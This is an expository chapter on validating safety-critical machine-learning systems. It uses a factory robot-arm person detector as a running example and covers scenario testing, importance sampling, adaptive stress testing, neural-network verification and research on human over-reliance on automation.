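Scenario-based testing, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes, puts a system through representative and dangerous situations instead of only counting miles or hours. For the robot arm, one scenario might be a worker who steps out from behind a shelf and reaches for a dropped screw. The tester can vary the worker's walking speed, direction, pose and clothing, what the worker is carrying, and the light. With ten values for each of these six details, the scenario has a million variants. Acting them all out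 at one every ten seconds would take about 116 days without a break, so testers run most of them in a simulator.

Accident records are a good source of test scenarios. NHTSA has sorted crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand and how they came into conflict, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). A factory could sort its near misses the same way. But records leave out events that have not happened yet, and nobody would think to add a scenario containing the sticker that triggers a backdoor.

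The share of scenarios that a system fails is not its failure rate, because testers deliberately choose difficult ones. The failure rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs in real work:

failure rate = Σ P(scenario) × P(failure in that scenario)

The earlier detector, which misses 2% of crouching workers, fails once in 5,000 approaches when 1% of them involve crouching. In a test where half the scenarios involve crouching, it would fail once in 100.

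### Making rare failures common

A simulator can also estimate the failure rate directly by imitating ordinary work and counting failures. If p is the probability of failure and n the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

If the probability of failure in a simulated run is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, nearly all of which end without a failure.

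Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester draws runs from a distribution Q in which failures are common, instead of the realistic distribution P, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. With I(x) = 1 if run x ends in failure and 0 if it does not, the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests a simulated car by making the surrounding drivers more aggressive than real ones, then converts the result to a crash rate for normal traffic.

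Suppose the detector fails only in a situation that comes up once in a million approaches, but under the sampling distribution Q it comes up once in ten runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 900 runs there will be about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million, with a relative error of 10%. This is the best case, because all the failures have the same weight.

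The method goes wrong if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose crouching workers account for 0.2 failures per million approaches, and workers walking backwards with a large panel account for the other 0.8. The tester knows only about crouching, so Q makes crouching failures happen in one run in ten but makes panel failures half as common as in reality. After 900 runs, the estimate will almost certainly be about 0.2 per million, a fifth of the true rate. The calculated error will still be about 10%, because it depends only on the failures seen in those runs.

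If a panel failure occurred, it would have a weight of 2, and the estimate would jump to more than 2,000 per million. A single run with a huge weight is therefore a useful warning, but the tester in this example has less than a one in 2,000 chance of seeing it.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing can find kinds of failure that the tester has not thought of. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure. A search program controls everything uncertain in the simulator, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other people. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

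Probabilities multiply along a path, so their logarithms add up, and the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one. Suppose the detector fails if a lamp burns out just as a worker steps in, which has a probability of one in 10,000. It also fails if a worker crouches, carries a panel and has the sun behind them, each with an independent probability of one in ten. The totals are

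ln(0.0001) = −9.2 and 3 × ln(0.1) = −6.9

The search would rank the second failure higher because it is ten times as likely. A search that ignored probability might return a case in which a worker sprints across the hall and dives at the arm. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driving system could avoid that crash, so finding it helps the developer little.

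The program learns from earlier runs which choices tend to lead towards a failure, and starts more runs with those choices. It does not need access to the internal workings of the system or the simulator. If the simulator does not expose its internal state, the program can choose the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates its random events.

Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which instructs pilots when aircraft come too close, by searching for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. ACAS X's developers used the results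 to improve the system and assess its risks.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. A factory could do this after every retraining, to find workers whom the new detector misses but the old one detected.

Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. The method does not give a failure rate, because thousands of less likely paths to failure can together be more probable than the most likely one. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that a system is safe, because the search may have been too short or the simulator may not contain the conditions that cause the failure.

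### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

A learning program can also choose the distribution Q for importance sampling. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues surrounded a simulated self-driving car with vehicles that mostly drove like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network made one of these vehicles do something dangerous, with a known probability that the researchers could use to calculate the importance weights.

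This network was hard to train because most moments in traffic have nothing to do with a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore trained it only on the critical moments, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, two-lane highway | 1.58 in 10 million | 3.21 in 1,000 |
| Tests needed, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
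| Tests needed, German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 |

Each highway test covered 400 metres, so the trained traffic cut the distance needed for a 30% margin of error from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000. Feng and colleagues report that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across all their experiments.

On the highway, crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but testing became only about 2,100 times faster. Unequal weights probably explain most of the difference, because an estimate that depends heavily on a few crashes needs more runs.

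Another version of the training made crashes even more frequent, but its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. The traffic was probably causing some kinds of crash very often and others almost never, as in the example with the panel. Feng and colleagues could detect the underestimate because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests for comparison. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid running those tests cannot make this comparison.

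Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among vehicles that existed only in a simulator, so this probably tested how the car reacted to traffic more than how well its sensors detected it.

### From the simulator to the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with ordinary runs of the same simulator. They assume the simulator represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving.

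*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a simulator can reproduce normal driving well and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong, because recordings contain so few of them. The paper corrects this by adjusting how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The calculation assumes that doubling the frequency of a mistake doubles the crashes it causes, so it needs several rounds of adjustment.

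This should make the simulated drivers more realistic, but it cannot add situations that rarely lead to human crashes. A simulator that matched every crash statistic might still contain no stopped school buses or police hand signals, both of which caused trouble for Waymo's cars.

Newer simulators learn to generate traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* introduces CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide how the simulated road users move. It is meant to correct biases in earlier simulators, where dangerous drivers may behave or move unlike real ones, or cause an unrealistic mix of crashes.

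Khan and colleagues describe generative models that produce artificial near misses for testing robots that work beside people. They warn that the randomness of these models makes certification harder. Testers can reduce this problem by saving every generated scene so that they can repeat a test exactly. Gaps in the generator's own training data are harder to deal with. A generator trained on the same recordings as the detector may have the same gaps, such as a lack of crouching workers.

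The best way to check how far a simulator can be trusted is to repeat some of its tests in reality. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a self-driving car on a test track. Runs that were safe in the simulator were usually safe on the track, but a substantial share of the simulated failures did not recur there. They repeated only a few runs with one car, so their results cannot be generalised to other simulators.

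A factory that makes this comparison should check whether the same approaches fail in both places. Suppose it stages 200 approaches and recreates each one in the simulator:

| | Fails in the factory | Works in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 1 | 9 |
| Works in the simulator | 9 | 181 |

The failure rate is 5% in both the simulator and the factory, and the results agree for 91% of approaches. But only one of the ten factory failures also occurs in the simulator, hardly more than the 0.5 expected by chance. Engineers who used this simulator to find and fix failures would spend most of their time on ones that do not happen in the factory.

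### Tests that need no labels

A simulator can output the worker's position automatically, but people have to label it in real pictures. Metamorphic testing avoids this labelling by checking how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. If a tester mirrors a 640-pixel-wide picture left to right, the detector's box around a worker should move from pixels 100–180 to pixels 460–540. If the detector finds a worker in only one of the two pictures, it has made a mistake in at least one of them.

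Testers can also make changes that should not move the box around the worker, such as darkening the picture slightly or adding a trolley in a far corner. In 2018 Yuchi Tian and colleagues added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road pictures and checked whether networks still chose about the same steering angle. Their program, DeepTest, found thousands of errors in three networks from a public self-driving competition. The number depends on how large a change in steering counts as an error. Those networks are now very old, but the method works on any network.

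Metamorphic tests detect inconsistent answers, so they can miss errors that a detector makes consistently. Suppose one detector misses a random 3% of workers in the original picture and, independently, a random 3% in the mirrored picture. Its two answers will differ for 5.8% of workers. A second detector misses every crouching worker in both pictures and nobody else. It passes every mirror test but is much more dangerous beside the arm.

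Testers also want to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This does not work for a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations for every picture. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

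In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues compared test pictures generated with and without the aim of increasing neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers. The researchers doubted that neuron coverage is a meaningful goal.

One reason may be that a unit's effect depends on which other units are on. A network of 300 units, each either on or off, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. A few hundred pictures could switch on every unit at least once and still test almost none of them.

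### Proof or counterexample

Formal verification can cover all the combinations at once. The user gives a network and a property to a program called a verifier. The property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. The verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the condition, but it may run out of time before doing either.

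A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two units that replace negative numbers with zero:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output = a + b

The property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates limits for each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the property. The verifier then splits the region at x = 0. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

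The first step is fast but can fail to prove a property that is true, as it did here. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* calls such a method sound but incomplete. Splitting fixes this, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. Good verifiers therefore calculate tight limits, which settle most cases without further splitting.

The standard example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores each of five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. The drone follows the instruction with the lowest score. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a set limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

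Researchers wrote ten such properties. They check four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 cases. The first verifiers took from seconds to days per case and never finished some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to examine, though it does not necessarily mean that aircraft would collide.

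The winner of the 2026 competition, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, achieved the following results on some of the tasks:

| Task | Adjustable values in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
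| Object recognition with a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | – | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The number of adjustable values is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times the size of the transformers, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers had two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, yet more than a third of their cases remained unsettled. The organisers of the last task deliberately chose many difficult cases. They chose from 60,000 cases, 5% of which α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

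Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and a newcomer called Agate had 955, which Agate's developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it recorded counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

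Even that record is not conclusive, because the organisers usually do not know the right answers. If verifiers give conflicting results, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but the task's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the task may not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that another program can check.

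### Why "detects every person" is not a property

For ACAS Xu, each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of distances. The input to the robot arm's detector is a list of colour values, so writing "detects every person" as a property would require defining the region of all lists that show a person. That would take a formula that decides, for any picture, whether it contains a person, and such a formula could itself replace the network as the detector.

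Developers therefore start from a picture whose contents they already know. One task in the competition used a simplified version of YOLO, a common object detector, on pictures of 52 × 52 pixels. Entrants had to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any sufficiently small change to the picture. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Like the certificates from random noise, each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so a proof about a picture of a standing worker does not apply once the worker crouches.

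Even a small camera movement can change many pixels. The camera movements in the table were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Knocking the camera beside the robot arm would move it much further.

Some researchers replace the pixels with meaningful inputs. They connect a picture-generating network to the network under test and treat the two as one. In another of the competition's tasks, the generator drew the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that controlled the surroundings. The property to check was that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the distance given to the generator. The cases covered small ranges of inputs, and the winner proved 8 of the 21 and found counterexamples for 12.

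A factory could use an image generator to produce pictures of workers at any distance and in any pose, then try to prove that its detector finds the worker in every one. But the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and someone would still have to show that real workers look like the ones in those pictures. A counterexample might also result from an error in the generator, such as a picture with no recognisable worker in it.

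Proof is more practical for the part of the system that receives the measured distance and sets the arm's speed. A verifier could check the property "if the distance is below 1.5 metres, the arm moves slowly" even if that part were a neural network, because the property is exact and involves a few numerical inputs. The proof would hold for every distance the camera might report, including one that is 0.8 metres too long.

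## How people respond to a more reliable algorithm

All the tests so far measure the algorithm alone. Beside the robot arm, a missed detection usually injures somebody only if the worker also fails to notice that the arm is still moving fast. The two of them fail together with probability

P(joint failure) = P(algorithm errs) × P(person misses the error, given that the algorithm errs)

Suppose the detector errs in one approach in 100 and workers miss 10% of those errors, so the pair fails once in 1,000 approaches. Better data and training then cut the detector's errors to one in 1,000 approaches. If workers still missed 10% of errors, joint failures would become ten times rarer. But if workers have stopped watching the arm and miss 40%, the pair fails once in 2,500 approaches, so joint failures are only 2.5 times rarer.

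Workers have a reason to stop watching when they see the detector fail less often. At six approaches an hour, a worker on eight-hour shifts sees the old detector fail about once every two shifts and the new one about once every 21.

A smaller improvement could make the pair less safe. If the detector's errors had only halved, to one in 200, and misses had still risen to 40%, the pair would fail once in 500 approaches, twice as often as before. A tenfold improvement cannot make the pair less safe, because misses would have to rise from 10% to 100% to cancel it.

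The second factor has to come from the errors the algorithm actually makes. A worker who crouches to pick up a screw is hard for the detector to find and is also unlikely to be looking at the arm, so multiplying the detector's average error rate by the workers' average miss rate would make the detector and worker together look safer than they are.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and cockpits. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing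 what they are.

Taking over is also hard, because manual skills fade without practice and an operator needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

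Her paper makes an argument but reports no new experiment. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a direct test in 1993. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Participants who only had to watch the engine system noticed nearly all of its failures.

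Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not correct this. The finding about divided attention is the relevant one here because the worker beside the robot arm also has an engine block to attend to.

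The 1993 experiment varied how steady the failure rate was, so it does not show what happens when failures become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in 2005, without any automation. People searched for a tool in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The same multiplication applies here. Tools became 50 times rarer, but the share of pictures with a missed tool fell only about 12-fold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. Most of the benefit remained, though the fall was much smaller than a proportional one would have been.

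Mica Endsley calls the wider pattern an "automation conundrum" in her review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators have less situation awareness, or knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. This makes them less likely to be able to take over when necessary.

### How much of the job the machine does

How people respond to an algorithm depends on how much of the task it takes over as well as on its reliability. A screen that shows the worker's distance from the arm leaves the worker to decide what to do, while an arm that slows by itself automates both the decision and the action. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on such differences in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies.

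The researchers ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked the results. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
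| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation broke down. The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

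The second figure is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. Tau also reflects only the order of the results, not their size. Onnasch and colleagues had to rely on order because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and they counted only statistically significant differences. A tau of −1 could therefore describe a small loss in every comparison.

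One of the 18 experiments, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, is close to the running case. People controlled a simulated robot arm during routine work and when something unusual happened. According to the meta-analysis, more automation consistently improved routine performance and reduced workload in this experiment, while situation awareness fell just as consistently.

Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if it matters that they can take over. That advice does not suit the robot arm, which leaves people no time to take over. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She argued that the process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

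### Evidence against a general rule

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict how people perform in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from small experiments. In their own experiment, licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator did not show the expected trade-off. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because students took part in 14 of its 18 experiments and experts in only three. It found no sign that expertise changed the result, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

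Earlier findings on driving are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself, and others did not. Some found that the driver's mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

People are sometimes very good at catching a machine's errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where software had shown staff some miscalculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could judge the case without the score.

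Checking less often can also be sensible. If a glance at the arm takes two seconds and the detector fails once in 1,000 approaches, a worker who glances on every approach spends over half an hour doing so per failure. Neville Moray, who studied how operators divide their attention, argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. For a worker who could lose a hand, that half hour is still worth spending, so an ideal observer would check often.

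People can rely too much on a bad aid as well. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. Busy people kept using a bad aid, although in principle they could have ignored it and done no worse than before. The 70% figure is an average from a line fitted through very different tasks, so it is unsuitable as a safety limit. An aid that misses 30% of workers would be unacceptable beside the arm even if people did slightly better with it than without it.

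Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people trusted the machine too little. Performance got worse with computer support because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The evidence therefore supports a tendency for attention to fall as reliability rises, but it does not establish a fixed rate. The rise from 10% to 40% in the example above is invented, and a factory would have to measure its own.

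### Updates that break old habits

People also learn which situations make an algorithm fail. Suppose the old detector misses workers only when they carry a large panel, which happens ten times in 1,000 approaches. Workers know this and step back when carrying one, so they catch nine of the ten errors. An update fixes this problem but makes the detector miss crouching workers five times in 1,000 approaches. Workers don't expect these errors and catch only one of the five. The update therefore halves the detector's errors but raises the number that workers also fail to catch from one to four.

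Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers played a game in which they inspected factory products, and for each one they could accept an algorithm's advice or work out the answer themselves. Accepting wrong advice cost them considerably more money than accepting correct advice earned. Players gradually learned which products the algorithm got wrong.

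Partway through, the researchers replaced the algorithm with a more accurate one. Teams did better if the new algorithm made errors only where the old one had, but they did worse than before the update if it made errors on products the old one had handled correctly. The game was artificial, since the errors followed a simple pattern and only money was at stake, but it isolates the cause well because the researchers controlled every error.

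Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility with the old version as

compatibility = (examples that both versions get right) / (examples that the old version gets right)

In the earlier retraining example, errors on 10,000 pictures fell from 300 to 250, but 100 of the 250 were new. The old detector was right on 9,700 pictures, and the new one was right on 9,600 of those, so the compatibility is 99.0%. A worker who relied on the old detector would be surprised by a new error in about one picture in 100.

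Ordinary retraining does not aim for compatibility. On three datasets, for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, Bansal and colleagues found that models retrained on more data were more accurate but made many new errors. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the training loss:

total loss = loss on all examples + λ × loss on the examples that the old version got right

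The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and higher values give up some accuracy for fewer surprises. On these datasets, developers could often gain a lot of compatibility while losing little accuracy.

The penalty amounts to weighting the training examples and carries the same risks. At λ = 2, a picture the old detector got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong. If the old detector missed crouching workers, the new one is trained less strongly to find them. If the labellers and the old detector both missed a crouching worker, training treats their shared mistake as a correct answer to preserve.

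A factory would not want to keep a dangerous error just because people are used to it. It should use the penalty to avoid new errors and tell workers which old errors the update has fixed. Workers can then stop stepping back with panels, although continuing does no harm.

### Is the pair better than either partner alone?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

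People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
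| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who can recognise birds can often tell when the AI has misidentified one, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

The joint-failure formula covers only half of this, because people can also overrule a correct answer. Write e for the algorithm's error rate, m for the share of its errors that the person misses and o for the share of correct answers that the person wrongly overrules. If the person always gets the answer right after noticing an error, the pair's total error rate is

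e × m + (1 − e) × o

Suppose the algorithm gets 1 case in 1,000 wrong (e), and the person working with it misses 40% of its errors (m) and overrules 0.5% of its correct answers (o). Together they get about 54 cases in 10,000 wrong, whereas the algorithm alone would get ten wrong. Four of the 54 are algorithm errors that the person missed, and the other 50 are correct answers that the person overruled. If m and o stay the same as the algorithm improves, wrongful overruling makes up a larger share of the errors.

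These two kinds of error can differ greatly in the harm they cause. A worker who needlessly stops the arm loses a few seconds, so the factory should accept many false alarms to prevent one collision. If a radiologist dismisses a correctly marked tumour, the patient may die.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. Its findings imply that there should now be more cases in which a person adds nothing, at least in tasks like those it covered. But most of the experiments gave people frequent errors to catch in a short session, so they provide little evidence about a person who encounters one error a month.

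### Trials in hospitals

Some of the best evidence from everyday work comes from hospitals. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each examination, which is the European standard. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read most of these examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

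Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were slightly more common, at 1.5% of women compared with 1.4%.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, come closer to a count of joint failures. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial's final report (*The Lancet*, early 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse, but it did not show that AI support prevented interval cancers. Some interval cancers are also not misses, because they grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at the screening.

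Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike, apart from chance variation, so the method very probably caused the difference in cancers found. But the method changed two things at once, adding software and removing a second reader from most examinations. The trial does not show how often a radiologist accepted a wrong score.

In a 2023 laboratory study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. They made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

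Even the experts got over half of the misleading cases wrong. These results do not apply directly to a clinic. The radiologists may have been less careful because no patient depended on their answers. But misleading cases were also far more common than in screening, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

A newer trial found a similar effect with a language model. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others.

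People may also get worse at working without the algorithm. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps but still did some examinations without it. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

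This is consistent with a loss of skill or attention, but the study was observational and compared two periods, and patients, workloads or schedules may have changed between them. Another reason for caution is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors' own detection fell by more than the software raised it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost much skill in three months.

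A randomised trial could separate these explanations if it assigned doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without the software for some months and then tested all the doctors without it. If the trial assigned patients instead, the same doctors might examine both groups. If those doctors came to depend on the software, they would do worse when examining patients without it, and the software would look more helpful than it is.

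### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Over-reliance does little harm on inputs that the algorithm almost always gets right. Suppose 99% of approaches are of familiar kinds, on which the detector errs once in 1,000 times, and 1% are unfamiliar, such as workers in new reflective overalls, on which it errs once in five. If workers miss 40% of errors in both cases, 10,000 approaches produce

9,900 × 0.001 × 0.4 ≈ 4 joint failures on familiar inputs

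100 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 joint failures on unfamiliar ones

One approach in 100 thus causes two thirds of the harm. The workers have no reason to be more careful during that approach, because the detector's good record comes from the other 99. A person could add the most in cases unlike the algorithm's training data, but *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin in which people tended to rely too much on the algorithm in those cases.

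An attacker makes this worse. The algorithm's error rate on successfully manipulated inputs is close to 100%, so the probability that both the algorithm and the person fail is about equal to the person's miss rate. Improving the algorithm from one error in 100 to one in 1,000 gives no protection on those inputs. If the improvement has raised the person's miss rate from 10% to 40%, attacks succeed four times as often. Wen and AbouRizk's network classified a picture of a helmet as a pencil sharpener, an error that a supervisor would have caught only if they were still checking the pictures.

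*Position* explores this with a simulation. A simulated person has a reliance score r, which changes after each task according to how good the algorithm's answer seemed, scored as d between 0 and 1. Leaving out other influences such as the risk of the task, the rule is

new r = 0.8 × old r + 0.2 × d

The person accepts the algorithm's answer if r is at least 0.7 and otherwise decides alone. If r starts at 0.8, an answer that scores 0.9 raises it to 0.82, and the person continues to accept the algorithm's answers. An answer that scores 0.1 would instead lower r from 0.8 to 0.66, and the person would then decide alone.

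The researchers then changed one assumption at a time and recorded the average error of the final decisions under attack. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 20% to 80% reduced the error, but the person's accuracy had a stronger effect. Lowering the threshold, so that the person accepted answers more readily, increased the error.

These results come from a simulation with no real users, and some follow almost directly from its assumptions. The attack cannot deceive the simulated person, so if that person is good at the task, anything that makes them decide alone more often must help. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed update rule is a simplification and that real people vary much more. The simulation helps identify which quantities to measure, above all how readily people accept the algorithm's answer and how accurate they are without it.

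Making people commit to their own answer before they see the algorithm's can reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the algorithm's answers did, though people liked the measures less. A worker reaching for a screw, unlike a radiologist, has no time to answer first.

### Testing the person and the algorithm together

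Testing a worker and a detector together requires the people who will do the job, and they need to do all their usual tasks during the test. Engineers who know they are testing a detector will watch the robot arm, whereas a worker also has screws to tighten and a production target to meet. In the 1993 flight experiment, participants with nothing else to do noticed almost every failure, which shows how much other tasks can matter.

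Failures in the test also have to be rare. Suppose the factory saves time by making the detector fail in one approach in ten. Workers see several failures a shift, stay alert and miss only 10% of them. Multiplying that 10% by the detector's real error rate of one in 1,000 gives one joint failure in 10,000 approaches. If workers would miss 40% of failures at the real error rate, the true figure is one in 2,500, and the test has made the worker and detector together look four times as safe as they are.

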